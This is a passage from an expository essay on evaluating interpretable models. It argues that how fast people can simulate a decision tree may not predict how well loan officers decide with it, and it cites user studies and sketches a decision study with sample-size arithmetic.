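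A loan officer could make the same kind of mistake as the people who overlooked the bathrooms. While she checks the applicant's balance and last missed payment against the tree, she may overlook a letter in the file saying that the applicant's employer is closing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that decision-making researchers call this the broken leg problem. A model may predict well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person.

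The experiments are large, and their main results appeared more than once, but they cover only one kind of model and one task. The participants were not estate agents, and they estimated a number instead of choosing between two outcomes. Someone following a single path through a decision tree also has less to read than someone using a table of weights, so a tree might distract people less.

Seeing inside the model did have benefits. The researchers designed the unusual apartments after noticing from the weights how much each bathroom added to the prediction, which would have been harder with a hidden model. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who could see the two-feature model began to make estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions, presumably because they had learned the weights. The bank could get the first benefit by having an analyst study the tree for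 weaknesses before any officer uses it.

### Simulating an AI system and deciding with its help

A smaller study, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), compared the two tasks directly. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI system, set to be right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients.

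One group of 183 people predicted what the system would decide. Another group made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw both the system's recommendation and an explanation. For half of the meals, the explanation showed four similar meals, and for the other half it listed the ingredients the system had recognized.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the system's decision | 64% | 64% |
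| Correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task alone would have made the two explanations look equally good, but in the decision task, people overruled the system's mistakes much more often when they saw similar meals. People who predicted the system's decisions trusted it more when they saw similar meals, while those who made their own decisions trusted it more when they saw the ingredients, even though the ingredients helped them less.

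Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people can't predict a system's decision without studying the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can skip it and accept the recommendation. The same could happen at the bank. Officers have to go through the tree to answer a timed quiz, but at work they may just read "refuse" at the top of the file.

The study is weaker evidence against response time than against accuracy. People rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding when predicting the system's decisions, and they also caught fewer mistakes with these lists. Measuring effort might therefore have identified the better explanation, even though people's predictions were equally accurate with both. But this is only one comparison, and the researchers report ratings of effort, not response times.

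Explanations helped overall. People with no AI system made 46% of the decisions correctly, those who saw only the system's recommendation made 68% correctly, and those who also saw an explanation made 74% correctly. The first two groups had only 18 and 19 people.

Simulation and decision studies also need to show participants different information, which makes it hard to measure both simulation and decision quality in the same people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered study, tested forward simulation on 20 cases and hid the AI's answer so that participants couldn't copy it. In a decision study, people normally see the answer.

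Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this by having people simulate the model before seeing its answer, but the simulated price stayed on the screen and could have acted as an anchor.

### Preferences for longer models

People's preferences also don't reliably show which models lead to better decisions. The doctors in Lavrač's 1999 article preferred longer decision trees, but that doesn't show they made better diagnoses with them.

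*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, 2018) reports a similar pattern for rules. People showed no strong preference for simple rules, and in some domains they slightly preferred longer ones. The paper is about plausibility, meaning how likely a user is to accept a rule as the explanation for a prediction. One bias it discusses is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a statement more probable when details are added to it. An officer might find "refuse, because the balance is high, a payment was missed and the applicant has just moved" more convincing than "refuse, because the balance is high". If a longer rule is convincing whether or not it is right, it could make the officer less likely to question a wrong refusal.

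People can also prefer an explanation that is less helpful for predicting a model's decisions. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the 231-person experiment mentioned earlier, in which people predicted a program's decisions better with a tree than with text but preferred the text. The program drove a car on a three-lane highway. Participants watched short videos and predicted what the car would do next, first without an explanation of its policy and then with one. With the explanation in view, participants who had a tree answered about one more of the four questions correctly than those who had text.

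The experiment supports trees as an aid to simulation, but it didn't measure whether people made better decisions with them. Predicting that a car will change lanes is different from deciding when to take the wheel. The tree's advantage over a simplified version of the text was also smaller for people with little experience of computer science, a group that probably includes many loan officers.

### Replacing simulation with the real task

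Lage and colleagues can reasonably reply that simulation is only a stand-in for the real task, and that the real task can replace it. The bank could keep the same candidate trees and search, but score each tree by the share of its mistakes that officers catch.

This answers the objection to the procedure, but a bank that has already chosen a tree by response time still doesn't know whether its officers make good decisions with that tree. How often officers catch mistakes is also harder to measure precisely than response time. Suppose nine officers each see eight of a tree's mistakes and catch about half. The margin of error on the difference between two such trees would be about plus or minus 16 percentage points, even if every answer were independent. Over ten rounds, chance differences would often guide the search. The bank would also need a new set of mistakes for every tree, because different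 trees misjudge different applicants.

For some users, simulation is close enough to the real task that no replacement is needed. One example is the defence attorney who checks a client's risk score. Another, mentioned by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, is field workers who apply decision rules themselves. The researchers found the small visible model easiest to simulate.

### Testing the link on two or three trees

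The bank can use response times to narrow its list and then run a decision study on the two or three best trees. Officers would decide on past applications, seeing the tree and its recommendation as they would at work, and the bank would compare their decisions with what happened to the loans. It can use only applications it approved, since it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

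The study has to include enough of each tree's mistakes. If each tree is wrong on a quarter of the files shown, an officer who sees 40 files per tree sees ten of its mistakes. Each officer should use every tree, on different files and in random order. Two more sets of files, one with no tree and one with only a recommendation, would show whether seeing the tree helps, as the extra groups did in the study of meals.

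The number of officers depends on how large a difference matters. Suppose officers catch 63% of one tree's mistakes and 48% of another's, as people did with the two explanations of meals. With ten mistakes per tree, and ignoring differences in how individual officers respond to each tree, the calculation is

```
variance of one officer's difference = (0.63 × 0.37 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 10 ≈ 0.048
officers needed                      = 0.048 × 7.85 / 0.15² ≈ 17
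```

That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though in practice the bank should recruit a few more officers. To detect a difference of 5 points, it would need about 150 officers, so a small study can only rule out large differences.

Because the study contains more mistakes than real work does, the bank has to weight the results. Here are invented results for two trees that are both 82% accurate:

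| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean simulation time | 14 s | 20 s |
| Correct decisions when the tree is right | 95% | 93% |
| Correct decisions when the tree is wrong | 30% | 45% |
| Correct decisions overall | 0.82 × 95 + 0.18 × 30 = 83.3% | 0.82 × 93 + 0.18 × 45 = 84.4% |

Officers simulate Tree A faster but decide slightly better with Tree B. Over 10,000 applications, Tree B would give the bank about 106 more correct decisions and take about 17 more hours if officers simulated it every time. Tree B is the better choice if avoiding a wrong decision is worth more to the bank than about nine minutes of an officer's time.

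The bank should ask the timed simulation questions after the decisions, on new files, so that officers don't have a simulated answer in mind when they decide. It also shouldn't ask them to think aloud. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions about meals, the participants' preferences resembled those of the people who had only predicted the system's decisions, probably because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

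The same study could test changes to the screen. Officers could record their own decision before they see the tree's, as people did in the third apartment experiment, or the program could flag unusual applications. Either change might help officers catch more mistakes than switching to another tree would.

If officers decide best with the tree they simulate fastest, a single study gives the bank only limited support for using response time in future. With three trees, the rankings by simulation speed and by decision quality would match by luck one time in six. If they matched again with three new trees, the chance of two lucky matches would be one in 36, and the bank would have better grounds for choosing its next tree by response time alone.
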